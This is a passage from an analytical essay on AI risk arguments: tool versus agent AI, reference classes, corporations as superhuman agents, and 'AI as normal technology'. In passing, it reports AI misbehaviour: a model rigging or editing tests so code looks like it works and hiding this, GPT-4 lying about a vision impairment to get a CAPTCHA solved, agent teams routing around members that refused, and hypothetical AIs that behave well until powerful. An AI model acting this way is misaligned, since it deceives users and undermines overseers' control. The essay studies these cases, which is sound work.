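These objections concern a particular design and don't depend on any analogy. They show that a superhuman adviser could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, since someone who reads a bad plan still has a chance to reject it. In a comment under Karnofsky's original post, Yudkowsky argued that calling a design a tool does little to make its mathematics safe, but he did not completely deny that tools might be safer.

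He also disputed the reference class by pointing to software that acts without human approval, such as the programs that reallocate a computer's memory, change a car's fuel mix, run factory robots or make high-frequency trades. We overlook this kind of software because we mostly notice the part we interact with. This is a good reply to the claim that most software runs as a tool, but it is weaker against the claim that most software could run as one. A trading program could print its orders for a human to approve, though its owner would lose money.

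### How the argument turned to reference classes

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. If someone found an efficient approximation to AIXI, they could write a program that calculates the best policy, prints it and answers questions about its effects, but has no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and repeat. They would automate more of the process only once the policies had proved reliable. Karnofsky thought such experimenting would be better than trying to work out a theory of safety before there was anything to test.

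Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can't represent the kind of purpose Karnofsky had in mind. It combines a vast number of programs to predict its own sensory input, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs stand for. People could program it to maximise something in its input, but not something in the outside world.

Karnofsky accepted that this sounded hard, but pointed out that ordinary software had repeatedly solved problems of the same kind. Google Maps, for example, also has limited inputs, and he would not understand a printout of its calculations, yet it makes useful predictions about roads and shows them in a form he can follow. He asked why AGI would be different.

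Yudkowsky first answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. Even the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations would be much harder to explain. He then objected to the form of the argument. He said that when people reason that X is like Y, and Y does Z, so X will do something similar, the conversation usually turns into "reference class tennis". There is no limit to the possible classes, and everyone has a different one.

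He gave three examples, from Perry Metzger, the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The table adds Karnofsky's reference class and one that a blogger called taw proposed in an earlier argument.

| Who | Favourite class | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Software such as Google Maps | AI will advise and people will decide |
| Metzger | Evolution by natural selection | Ruthless competition will continue |
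| Hanson | The farming and industrial revolutions | Many AIs will compete, with living standards near the bare minimum |
| Kurzweil | Technologies that improve exponentially | The improvement will continue and will benefit humanity |
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing of the kind will happen |

Yudkowsky contrasted these arguments with his conversations with Nick Bostrom, who was more optimistic about AI that only answers questions. They would describe a design and discuss how it would work, without insisting that it had to turn out like something else.

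Karnofsky replied that they disagreed about how useful such comparisons can be, and asked for examples of existing algorithms that developers had needed to prove safe in advance. One reader suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation system, where mistakes do much more harm than they do on a website. Another added that a cryptographic scheme can fail even after many researchers have checked the proof, since an attacker may be able to work out the key from how long the computer takes. These readers were also swapping reference classes, but they said which feature mattered, which was how much harm a failure would do. Swapping classes can be useful when, as here, it lets people ask whether AI shares a specific feature.

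### The three marks

Yudkowsky had used the phrase "reference class tennis" by March 2010 in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, which criticised Hanson and taw and explained when the outside view does work. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before. Yudkowsky compared predicting the next essay to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* explains that the dispute is about how far this reasoning extends. Hanson thinks it covers forecasts about the distant future, while Yudkowsky thinks AI does not belong to any class of things we have seen before.

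In the 2012 thread, Yudkowsky gave three marks of reference class tennis:

1. There are many possible classes, and everyone has a different favourite.
2. The new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, if they form a natural group at all and nobody chose them to suit the conclusion.
3. People cite the class in order to close the discussion, for instance by saying that it always happens like that.

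One commenter in the thread objected that Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis too, because he had put AI in the class of things best understood by studying the details and ignoring how similar cases turned out. On this view, he was scoring a point while claiming not to play. Someone replied that, by this reasoning, atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour.

The objection is partly right, because reasoning from details has its own track record, which is sometimes poor, as Kahneman's textbook team found. But people can check the claims in a detailed argument one at a time. For example, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could discuss whether AIXI can represent a goal in the outside world, and the answer doesn't depend on which reference class AI belongs to.

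Another objection was that the other side's comparison has to be unsound to meet the definition. If Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps is sound, it lacks the second and third marks, so it isn't reference class tennis. Anyone who uses the label therefore has to show first that the comparison is unsound, and after that the label adds nothing. The person who made this objection had usually agreed with Yudkowsky about outside views and had grown fond of the phrase.

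This seems right about the label, but the marks can still be useful as separate questions. Yudkowsky used them this way when someone asked whether they applied to Karnofsky. He thought the first was obviously present. He would argue strongly that the second was too, though he considered this open to dispute, and he found only small, forgivable traces of the third.

### Trying the marks on Yudkowsky's own comparisons

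The first mark describes the whole debate and applies to Yudkowsky as much as to anyone else, so it can't show that one side is at fault.

The third mark is easier to apply fairly, because we can see how people respond to objections. Hanson complained in 2010 that he had spent far more time than most people engaging with arguments about AI, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end the discussion, though one post had. Karnofsky wrote out a design and asked for counterexamples. Yudkowsky told him that anyone who tries to extend a route-finding program until it becomes an AI is doomed, and that "all the experienced people know you're doomed". His reason was that AI requires solving problems about thinking itself. But the remark about experienced people fits the third mark at least as well as anything in Karnofsky's argument.

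The second mark is the hardest to apply. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a reference class, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and to the arrival of human design in a world that only evolution had shaped. He would conclude from these that people who expect things to continue roughly as before end up looking far too cautious.

Those two events have very little in common. Self-improving AI could easily be closer to human design than human design is to the first living cells, so it is hard to call AI the odd one out. Google Maps and the restaurant guide Yelp, by contrast, are so alike that AGI will almost certainly differ from them more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky's class therefore does better than Karnofsky's on the second mark, but mainly because its members are less alike, which makes it worse evidence. The essay experiment was convincing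 because it had many very similar cases and nearly all of them turned out the same way.

The second mark also covers whether someone chose the members to suit the conclusion, and Yudkowsky's class does badly on this. He described it as a class of huge changes, so it includes only events that turned out to be huge. Placing AI in it assumes that AI will be a huge change, which a sceptic would dispute.

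In fairness, he offered this class to show how easy the game is, and said he would rather reason about causes and make vaguer predictions. The marks also don't apply to every comparison. Yudkowsky uses Stockfish to show that we can sometimes predict who will win without predicting the moves, and one example is enough for that. The marks would apply if someone treated Stockfish's record as evidence that AI would defeat humanity, because chess games resemble one another much more than they resemble a real conflict.

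We can therefore apply the marks even-handedly if we replace the second one, which compares differences, with three questions: how many cases the class contains, how alike they are in the ways that matter, and whether its author picked them without looking at how they turned out. Karnofsky's class has plenty of cases, but as Yudkowsky's examples of cars and robots show, it leaves out much of the software that acts without a person's approval.

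### Why people turn tools into agents

If programmers can easily change a program from "do it" to "explain it", they can easily change it back. A system administrator who commented under Karnofsky's post described routinely writing programs that answered a question and, once they were reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Even after long experience, the results could still be surprising.

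Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that economic pressure would push all AI toward becoming agents. Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Making the program a thousand times faster cuts the total only from two seconds to just over one. Removing the person as well cuts it to a thousandth of a second. The owner therefore loses more by waiting for a human as the AI gets better.

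The human may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs but still helped a lot by choosing among their suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern also pointed out that people would rather be driven to their destination than get good driving directions. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift from programs that advise to programs that act, but the pressure for it would remain.

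Gwern's second argument was that agents would be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. But Gwern defines action so broadly that a program takes an action when it chooses which photos to study next, even though it may have no way to spend money or send a message. An AI could learn like an agent and then only give advice. Gwern also lists a dissenting 2019 work in which the researcher Eric Drexler argues that specialised tools will win in the market anyway.

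*Tools want to become agents* (2014) suggests that a tool AI could itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks an AI for the best plan, the plan should make good use of everything that person has, including the AI. The AI may be the most capable thing they own, so the best plan might be to let it act. The argument doesn't require the AI to want anything, and the person could still refuse.

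### What happened to the forecast

Gwern's economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects statements from companies that were trying to build agents. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. By late 2026, anyone with a subscription could ask a model to launch a business, as Mollick did.

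Many people still use the same models only to get answers, so Karnofsky was right that capable AI can work as an adviser, but he was wrong to expect this to be the usual form. The distinction between tools and agents is still in use. The research organisation RAND has modelled the economics of a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which AI can do tasks on its own at least as well as people.

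Karnofsky also pictured a program whose steps were visible in its code. Today's models are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, so nobody can point to the line that scores the options. He had allowed for this possibility, writing that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it, might rule out tools but would probably rule out the Institute's approach too. Developers can still decide whether a model's output goes to a person or straight to a computer, but they have lost the clear view of its reasoning that was supposed to make a tool safe.

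Some early incidents bear on his claim that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone. The book's website quotes Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the values the tests expected, or by changing the tests. Users also said that it hid some of the cheating in other files. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described an older case in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

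Both models were acting as agents, so these cases don't show what a pure adviser would do. But the programming case is relevant to advisers too. The users wanted working code, and the model, without being told to, gave them code that only looked as if it worked. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the training, which rewards cheating that goes undetected. The same thing could happen to a model whose only job is to explain plans, if its training rewarded explanations that people found convincing. A person who approved every step could still approve a bad plan.

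### Whether agents are still tools

People also use "tool" to mean something whose owner is responsible for what it does, even when it acts without permission. If a factory robot injures a visitor, the factory is responsible, even though nobody approved that particular movement. The owner of a guard dog may have to pay for a bite, even though the dog has aims of its own. So the spread of AI agents does not refute the view that AI is a tool and that companies should be responsible for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, hold a broader version of this view.

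Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that this view is out of date. (The title refers to the proverbial gorilla that nobody in the room can ignore, not to the gorilla problem.) They think lawmakers are in an "analogy trap", treating AI sometimes as a product, sometimes as a platform and sometimes as infrastructure, which leads to conflicting rules. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. A system qualifies if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it.

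One of their examples is navigation software, which was also Karnofsky's example of a tool. Both descriptions are accurate. A single driver can ignore the suggested route, but when millions of drivers follow the suggestions, they change traffic across a whole city, including for people who have never used the app. Gwern noted that these apps may even make traffic worse by giving each driver the route that looks best for them alone. Karnofsky was asking whether the user can refuse a suggestion, and the answer tells us little about what happens when nearly everyone follows the suggestions.

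The test seems too broad, though. Drivers arrange their behaviour around traffic lights, treat a red light as an instruction and can't override it, but a traffic light is not an actor in society. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that the systems they mean are also opaque, even to the people who build them, and hard to remove once institutions depend on them. Those are good reasons to regulate a system more closely, but they concern how it works and where people use it, so regulators could act on them without deciding whether to call it an actor.

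The bigger disagreement is about responsibility. The paper cites scholars who see a growing "responsibility gap", in which AI makes decisions and nobody fully answers for them. Suppose a fraud detection system freezes a customer's account and nobody at the bank can explain why. Under the ownership view, the customer can still complain to the bank, which chose the system and can pay compensation. If the system counted as a separate actor, the bank might be able to blame it instead. The paper supports its proposal by comparing AI to companies, which the law came to treat as actors because people were already dealing with them that way. But a company has assets that a court can seize, while an AI without legal personhood owns nothing. So it makes sense to keep holding owners responsible for ordinary harms, whatever else we call the system.

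Ownership tells us much less about whether people could control superhuman AI. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only about harms it could pay for and that a court could still make it pay for. If an AI took over its owner's computers and locked the staff out, it would still be the owner's property, but the owner could no longer switch it off.

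## Corporations as existing superhuman agents

Some writers treat corporations as a preview of AI. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small, but that few people recognise that we already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations.

Corporations are an appealing analogy for superhuman AI because a company can do things that no individual can. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than any one person in it can. A company may also pursue a goal, such as a higher share price, that few of its staff would choose for themselves. And governments control companies only partly, through laws that companies sometimes break and often lobby to change.

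People draw opposite conclusions from the comparison with corporations. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also a great force for good because they compete to provide products and services. It predicts that competing machines will be much less of a nightmare than people fear. Others use the comparison to argue that capitalism is the real danger, that AI will drift away from human goals, or that the usual case for AI catastrophe must be flawed.

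### Whether fear of AI is really fear of capitalism

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave a bit like this. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang thinks technologists imagine an AI that stops at nothing because that is how they run their companies, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon is a much bigger worry than such an AI.

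This might explain why some people find AI frightening, but a belief can have a suspicious origin and still be true. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) compares the argument to saying that stars resemble fusion power plants, so stars are the real fusion plants and nobody will ever build one. He also disputes the history, noting that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry, and scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it, before Silicon Valley's billionaires did.

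Alexander accepts part of the comparison. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for getting elected. He calls such processes non-human optimisers and expects superhuman AI to be another, so it would resemble a corporation in some ways but not all. For example, everyone at Facebook knows that people value their offline friendships, but the company has little incentive to act on this. An AI could likewise understand what people value and not care.

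The Facebook example also helps to answer Chiang's point about insight. Chiang found it odd that an AI could be clever enough to destroy civilisation yet unable to ask whether strawberries were worth it, until realising that corporations have the same fault. Their leaders are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If that is right, a system can contain all the insight it needs and still carry on doing harm, so we can't count on a very intelligent AI to notice a terrible mistake and stop.

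Some of Alexander's readers thought Chiang was mainly criticising capitalism, and that Alexander had missed this. One said that if capitalism is dangerous for the reasons people think AI is dangerous, that doesn't show that AI is safe. That seems right, although Chiang also wrote that the fears, while genuine, need not reflect a real threat. Another reader thought the two worries were the same, since companies seeking profit are the most likely to build powerful AI.

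*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) provides some evidence for this last view. It tested language models in a corporate role where they judged possible safety problems. Adding one sentence that named profitability as the main objective made the models more permissive, even though the sentence did not tell them to discount risk. Milder phrases such as "sound business judgment" had the same effect. The effect appeared only in borderline cases, and each trial used a single document, so the result does not show that models will ignore obvious dangers. It still matters because borderline cases are where a company most needs someone to speak up.

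### How a group can behave worse than its members

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the comparison more cautiously in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that corporations such as Coca-Cola are made of human parts but often pursue things that aren't "an uncomplicated average of the goals and desires" of those humans. This gives us a reason not to assume that a system will share the goals of its parts, but it doesn't show how bad the result will be.

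Researchers can now check this directly in AI. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents built from the same model. In ten of the tasks, a client wanted a business proposal. The researchers based each of these tasks on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal the lender Countrywide had once pursued through discriminatory lending. The team members had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another.

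With Anthropic's model Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well proposals followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a seven-point scale. They also refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. For a proposal to increase painkiller sales, single agents averaged 5.16 on ethics and teams averaged 3.42.

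Part of the explanation is familiar from human offices. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem lost sight of the ethical constraints on the whole project. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed the work among themselves.

The researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. They also don't claim that every model shows it. Another AI did most of the grading, but people who rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system wrote them found the same gap. These results are much better evidence about AI than Coca-Cola is, and they support Cotra's warning.

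### Whether the case for AI catastrophe proves too much

An argument that nobody should swallow anything that can kill in large amounts proves too much, because it also rules out water. Its author probably had a rough amount in mind and needs to state it.

Katja Grace, who also worked out what ants might charge for cleaning, made this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace took a standard argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and put corporations in place of AI. A couple of pieces didn't carry over, but the result goes roughly like this:

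1. Corporations will probably pursue goals, because pursuing goals is useful.
2. Their goals will probably be terrible for humans. Nobody knows how to specify a good goal or make a corporation adopt it, while a bad one, such as maximising revenue, can work well for a time.
3. Corporations are more capable than individual people, so they will take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gaining power and resources.
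4. So the future will very likely be bad.

Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. Grace considers some obvious explanations: corporations are made of humans who can rein them in, they aren't smart enough, or they aren't coherent enough. Grace replies that if one of these is the reason we are safe from corporations, the argument about AI should mention it and apply only to systems for which it isn't true. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also calls for an explanation of why corporations are not an existential risk.

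This is a fair request, and any version of the argument that relies only on bad goals and abilities beyond those of one person fails to meet it. But this doesn't show that AI is safe. Grace still considers catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

Proponents can fix the argument by restricting it to systems that could overpower all of humanity and then manage without us. No corporation can do either. As an answer in the online discussion *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* points out, corporations rely on humans and so have no incentive to get rid of them. The restricted argument no longer applies to corporations, but its proponents must now show that AI will gain both abilities, which is harder than the original version made it seem.

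Corporations may also be too comforting a reference class. They operate under governments that don't let them keep nuclear weapons. Governments are human organisations too, and more powerful ones. Some have killed millions of people, and a few could destroy most of the world's large cities in an afternoon. Someone who used governments as the analogy instead would be less inclined to dismiss an argument because it predicts disaster from powerful organisations.

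### What a company can do that its best people can't

Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences* offers several of the explanations that Grace asked for. He argues that companies far surpass individuals only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any single engineer could, because its staff can work on different parts. But if Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an online game against thousands of people who voted on each move.

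Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. To see the difference, suppose each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of thinking of a certain good plan. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 employees it is over 99%. But if no human could think of the plan, the chance is zero however many people the company hires. And a plan achieves nothing if the managers can't tell that it is good.

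Companies also miss many strategies that humans can think of. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* argues that if a company always found the best way to reach its goals, we could get the best nuclear plant anyone can imagine just by writing a good enough contract for it.

So corporations are superhuman at some tasks, but not at nearly all of them. We can learn little from their record about an opponent that could out-plan every human, but it may be more useful for understanding today's AI, whose abilities are also uneven.

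Yudkowsky lists further differences, and says that anyone who argues from corporations to superintelligence while these differences matter is playing reference class tennis. Some of these differences follow from AI being software, which developers can copy and run faster on better hardware. Others are predictions, such as the claim that the leading AI may turn a two-month lead over its rivals into an overwhelming one. He also includes a motive to kill everyone, because he assumes an AI that wants only paperclips. A sceptic has to accept the claims about software but can reasonably ask for more argument for the rest.

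### Whether law and competition would restrain AI

Some people conclude that law and competition would keep AI tolerable because they keep corporations tolerable. We can test this by listing the conditions that make these restraints work on companies and asking whether those conditions would hold for AI.

| What restrains a company | Whether it would hold for AI |
|---|---|
| Staff can refuse orders, leak documents or testify | Only if people still do essential work, or AI staff would act the same way |
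| Managers fear prison and disgrace | Yes for human owners, probably not for the AI |
| Courts can find the company and seize its assets | Only if someone can trace each AI to an owner |
| The company moves about as fast as its regulators | Not for work done on computers |
| The company can't copy its best people | No, because AI is software |
| Rivals and governments are about as capable | Yes, unless one AI gets far ahead |
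| The company needs human workers and customers | At first, but perhaps not later |

Human staff may be the most important restraint on corporations. Yudkowsky notes that even a tobacco company consists entirely of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a company without human staff. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of code, and no employee would put anything ahead of the company's profits. Patel is only 25% sure that this is roughly how such firms will work, and he presents the lack of conflicting interests as a gain in efficiency. But it could harm outsiders, who sometimes depend on employees who care about something besides profit.

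Developers could train AI staff to refuse harmful orders, and the single agents that Shen and colleagues tested often refused. But when an agent in a team refused, the others usually worked around it. Human managers also work around reluctant employees, but those employees can then go to a journalist or a regulator. AI staff could have a similar channel if companies were willing to give them one.

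People might instead supervise AI from above. Fortune (2026) describes Miessler's vision of companies run by AI, in which the remaining humans hold the AI accountable. Shareholders already face a version of this task with human managers, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the view that AI alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance." Patel expects the problem to get worse in an automated firm, because the AI managers would know everything that happens in the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

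Supervision also takes time. Cotra finds the economy much less scary than AI partly because the economy has moved at a human pace. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to investigate how a company sets its prices. If managers change prices once a month, they will make 18 changes before the regulator finishes. If an AI changes them every minute, it will make nearly 800,000. The difference would be much smaller for a company that has to build a factory before it can do any harm. Regulators could also use AI to speed up their own work.

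The law restrains companies partly by threatening the people inside them. Yudkowsky points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the company would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. An AI might not mind prison or its equivalent. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that the law should not treat AI as a person just because it treats corporations as persons. Courts can trace a corporation's decisions back to humans. Limited liability already tempts those humans to take risks at other people's expense, and extending similar protection to AI would add to the problem.

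If owners stay responsible, the threat of penalties can still deter them, but someone has to work out whose AI did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that this is difficult because AIs have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge or vanish. The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals. A court needs only thin identification to make an owner pay. Deterring the AI itself would also require thick identification, because punishing one copy achieves little if a different copy made the decision and a third will make the next.

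Copying could also change competition. Patel quotes Gwern, who asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answers that companies are made of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy a whole successful team and put it to work in another industry. Patel adds the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist to avoid the costs of dealing with outsiders, and grow larger when coordinating work internally gets cheaper. Copies of the same AI could coordinate very cheaply, so firms would probably become much bigger.

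Patel still doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy. A firm needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are working, and one that grows too large may lose this feedback from the market. This is a good reason to expect a giant firm to become inefficient, but it could still be a monopoly. Its inefficiency would also offer little protection if it had already become strong enough to ignore its competitors and the government.

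Even if many AI firms kept competing, people would benefit only if the firms needed something from them. In the Fortune article, the economist Alex Imas objects that if nobody is working, nobody is buying products. That would give firms a reason to keep people supplied with money, but firms can also sell to each other. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) discusses automating corporations themselves and compares the possible result to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory where they mine more resources. Such an economy could be fiercely competitive and do nothing for humans.

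Governments could preserve some of these restraints. They could require a named person to answer for every AI agent, or make automated firms pause before large transactions, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Following these rules would cost money, so a firm that ignored them would have an advantage over competitors that obeyed. Governments would therefore have to enforce the rules on every firm, including those in other countries.

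## Past technologies as the reference class for advanced AI

Rules for automated firms would help only if governments had time to write and enforce them. The history of electricity suggests they would have time. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old gears and belts, which saved very little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, with power wherever they needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took about 40 years from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

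In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take a similar path. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive over decades, that institutions will adapt along the way, and that people can and should stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Those effects could still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

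### Why powerful technologies spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from the later steps of building products with it and getting people to use them. For example, a language model is a method, and a coding assistant is a product built with it. Programmers may start using the assistant within a month, but their company may need years to change whom it hires and how it checks their work. A better model does little to speed up those changes.

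The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarizes, found that they came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine. One reason is that steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. If industries that make up 5% of an economy double their output in a decade and nothing else changes, the whole economy grows by only 5%.

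Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption further. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to catch. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases.

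"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as an example of how safety concerns slow development. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars needed over two decades of practice because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Although 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

### What history suggests about control

Companies have often competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants as examples, and say that this kind of competition ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents. They think regulation can do the same for AI. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most cautious and is now ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence.

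So the word "normal" is only partly reassuring. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of their point, bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of "safety chaos" are normal for a new technology. That is tolerable as long as people survive the chaos. When a steamboat exploded and killed passengers, everyone else could still pass a law, but if an AI took control of the whole world, nobody would be able to regulate it.

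Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone would give an AI a lot of power without testing it first. A robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them "as quickly as possible" would fail in testing long before it ran anything important. This is a good answer to fears of an AI that misunderstands instructions, but an AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help people detect it.

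They also think "superintelligence" is a poor guide to policy, because what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Like the writers who trace our control over gorillas to culture, they credit human power to technology rather than biology. They see AI as another such technology, so they compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and expect the people to keep up at most tasks. For instance, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections. As with chess, though, the people's advantage depends on having AI they can trust.

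The choice of comparison affects policy because measures against one danger can worsen another. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people using it against each other, and concentrating it in a few companies makes some of those dangers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience, for example by fixing weak computer systems before anyone attacks them.

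### The AI Futures Project's rival comparisons

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply by Scott Alexander and colleagues, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, usually by offering a different comparison.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor compare | AI Futures Project compares |
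|---|---|---|
| How fast will people adopt AI? | Hospitals and courts that still use old statistics | Doctors and lawyers who use chatbots without waiting for permission |
| How fast can AI learn from the real world? | Self-driving cars, which took over 20 years | Teenagers, who learn to drive in months |
| Does "superintelligence" mean anything? | Species, which nobody can rank on one scale | Size, which is also hard to define, though a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person |
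| Is control enough if AI isn't aligned? | Email filters that stop phishing | Spy agencies, which also have to make sure their own staff are loyal |
| Should policy rest on speculative risks? | An asteroid whose danger further measurement settled | Covid-19 in early March 2020 |
| Should we prepare for distant problems? | People in the early Industrial Revolution, who could not have foreseen computers | Antibiotic resistance, where earlier action would have helped |

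Most of the replies identify a feature that could change the answer, so the debate is more than reference class tennis. For adoption, the feature is who sets the pace. Alexander and colleagues think the boldest users do, and cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures lump together trivial and serious uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024.

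The AI Futures Project has a better argument, based on a scenario that mainly involves AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready, without the approval a hospital would need. Decades of delay elsewhere in the economy would do little to slow the company down. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out the armed forces' use of AI.

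Teenage drivers show that learning to drive doesn't inherently take 20 years of practice, but they are weaker evidence that AI could soon learn as quickly. A reader who had taught motorcycle riding pointed out that students steer in a way that seems backwards, without being taught to or noticing that they do. They may be reusing abilities that evolved for something else, which AI would have to get another way.

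The Covid comparison comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, who described two camps on March 3, 2020. The "growthers" saw cases rising exponentially and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" thought this unlikely because the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The growthers were right, but the AI Futures Project admits that it picked a fear that came true, unlike the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. One such case can't show how often fears come true, but it does show that doubting a forecast is different from having evidence that we are safe.

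Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies as evidence about how quickly AI will change society. They hold that no useful reference class exists for the risk of catastrophe, so they don't claim that history shows this risk to be low. Their case for safety depends much less on history than on whether people can control AI.

### What the two sides have agreed and conceded

In November 2025, both sides signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

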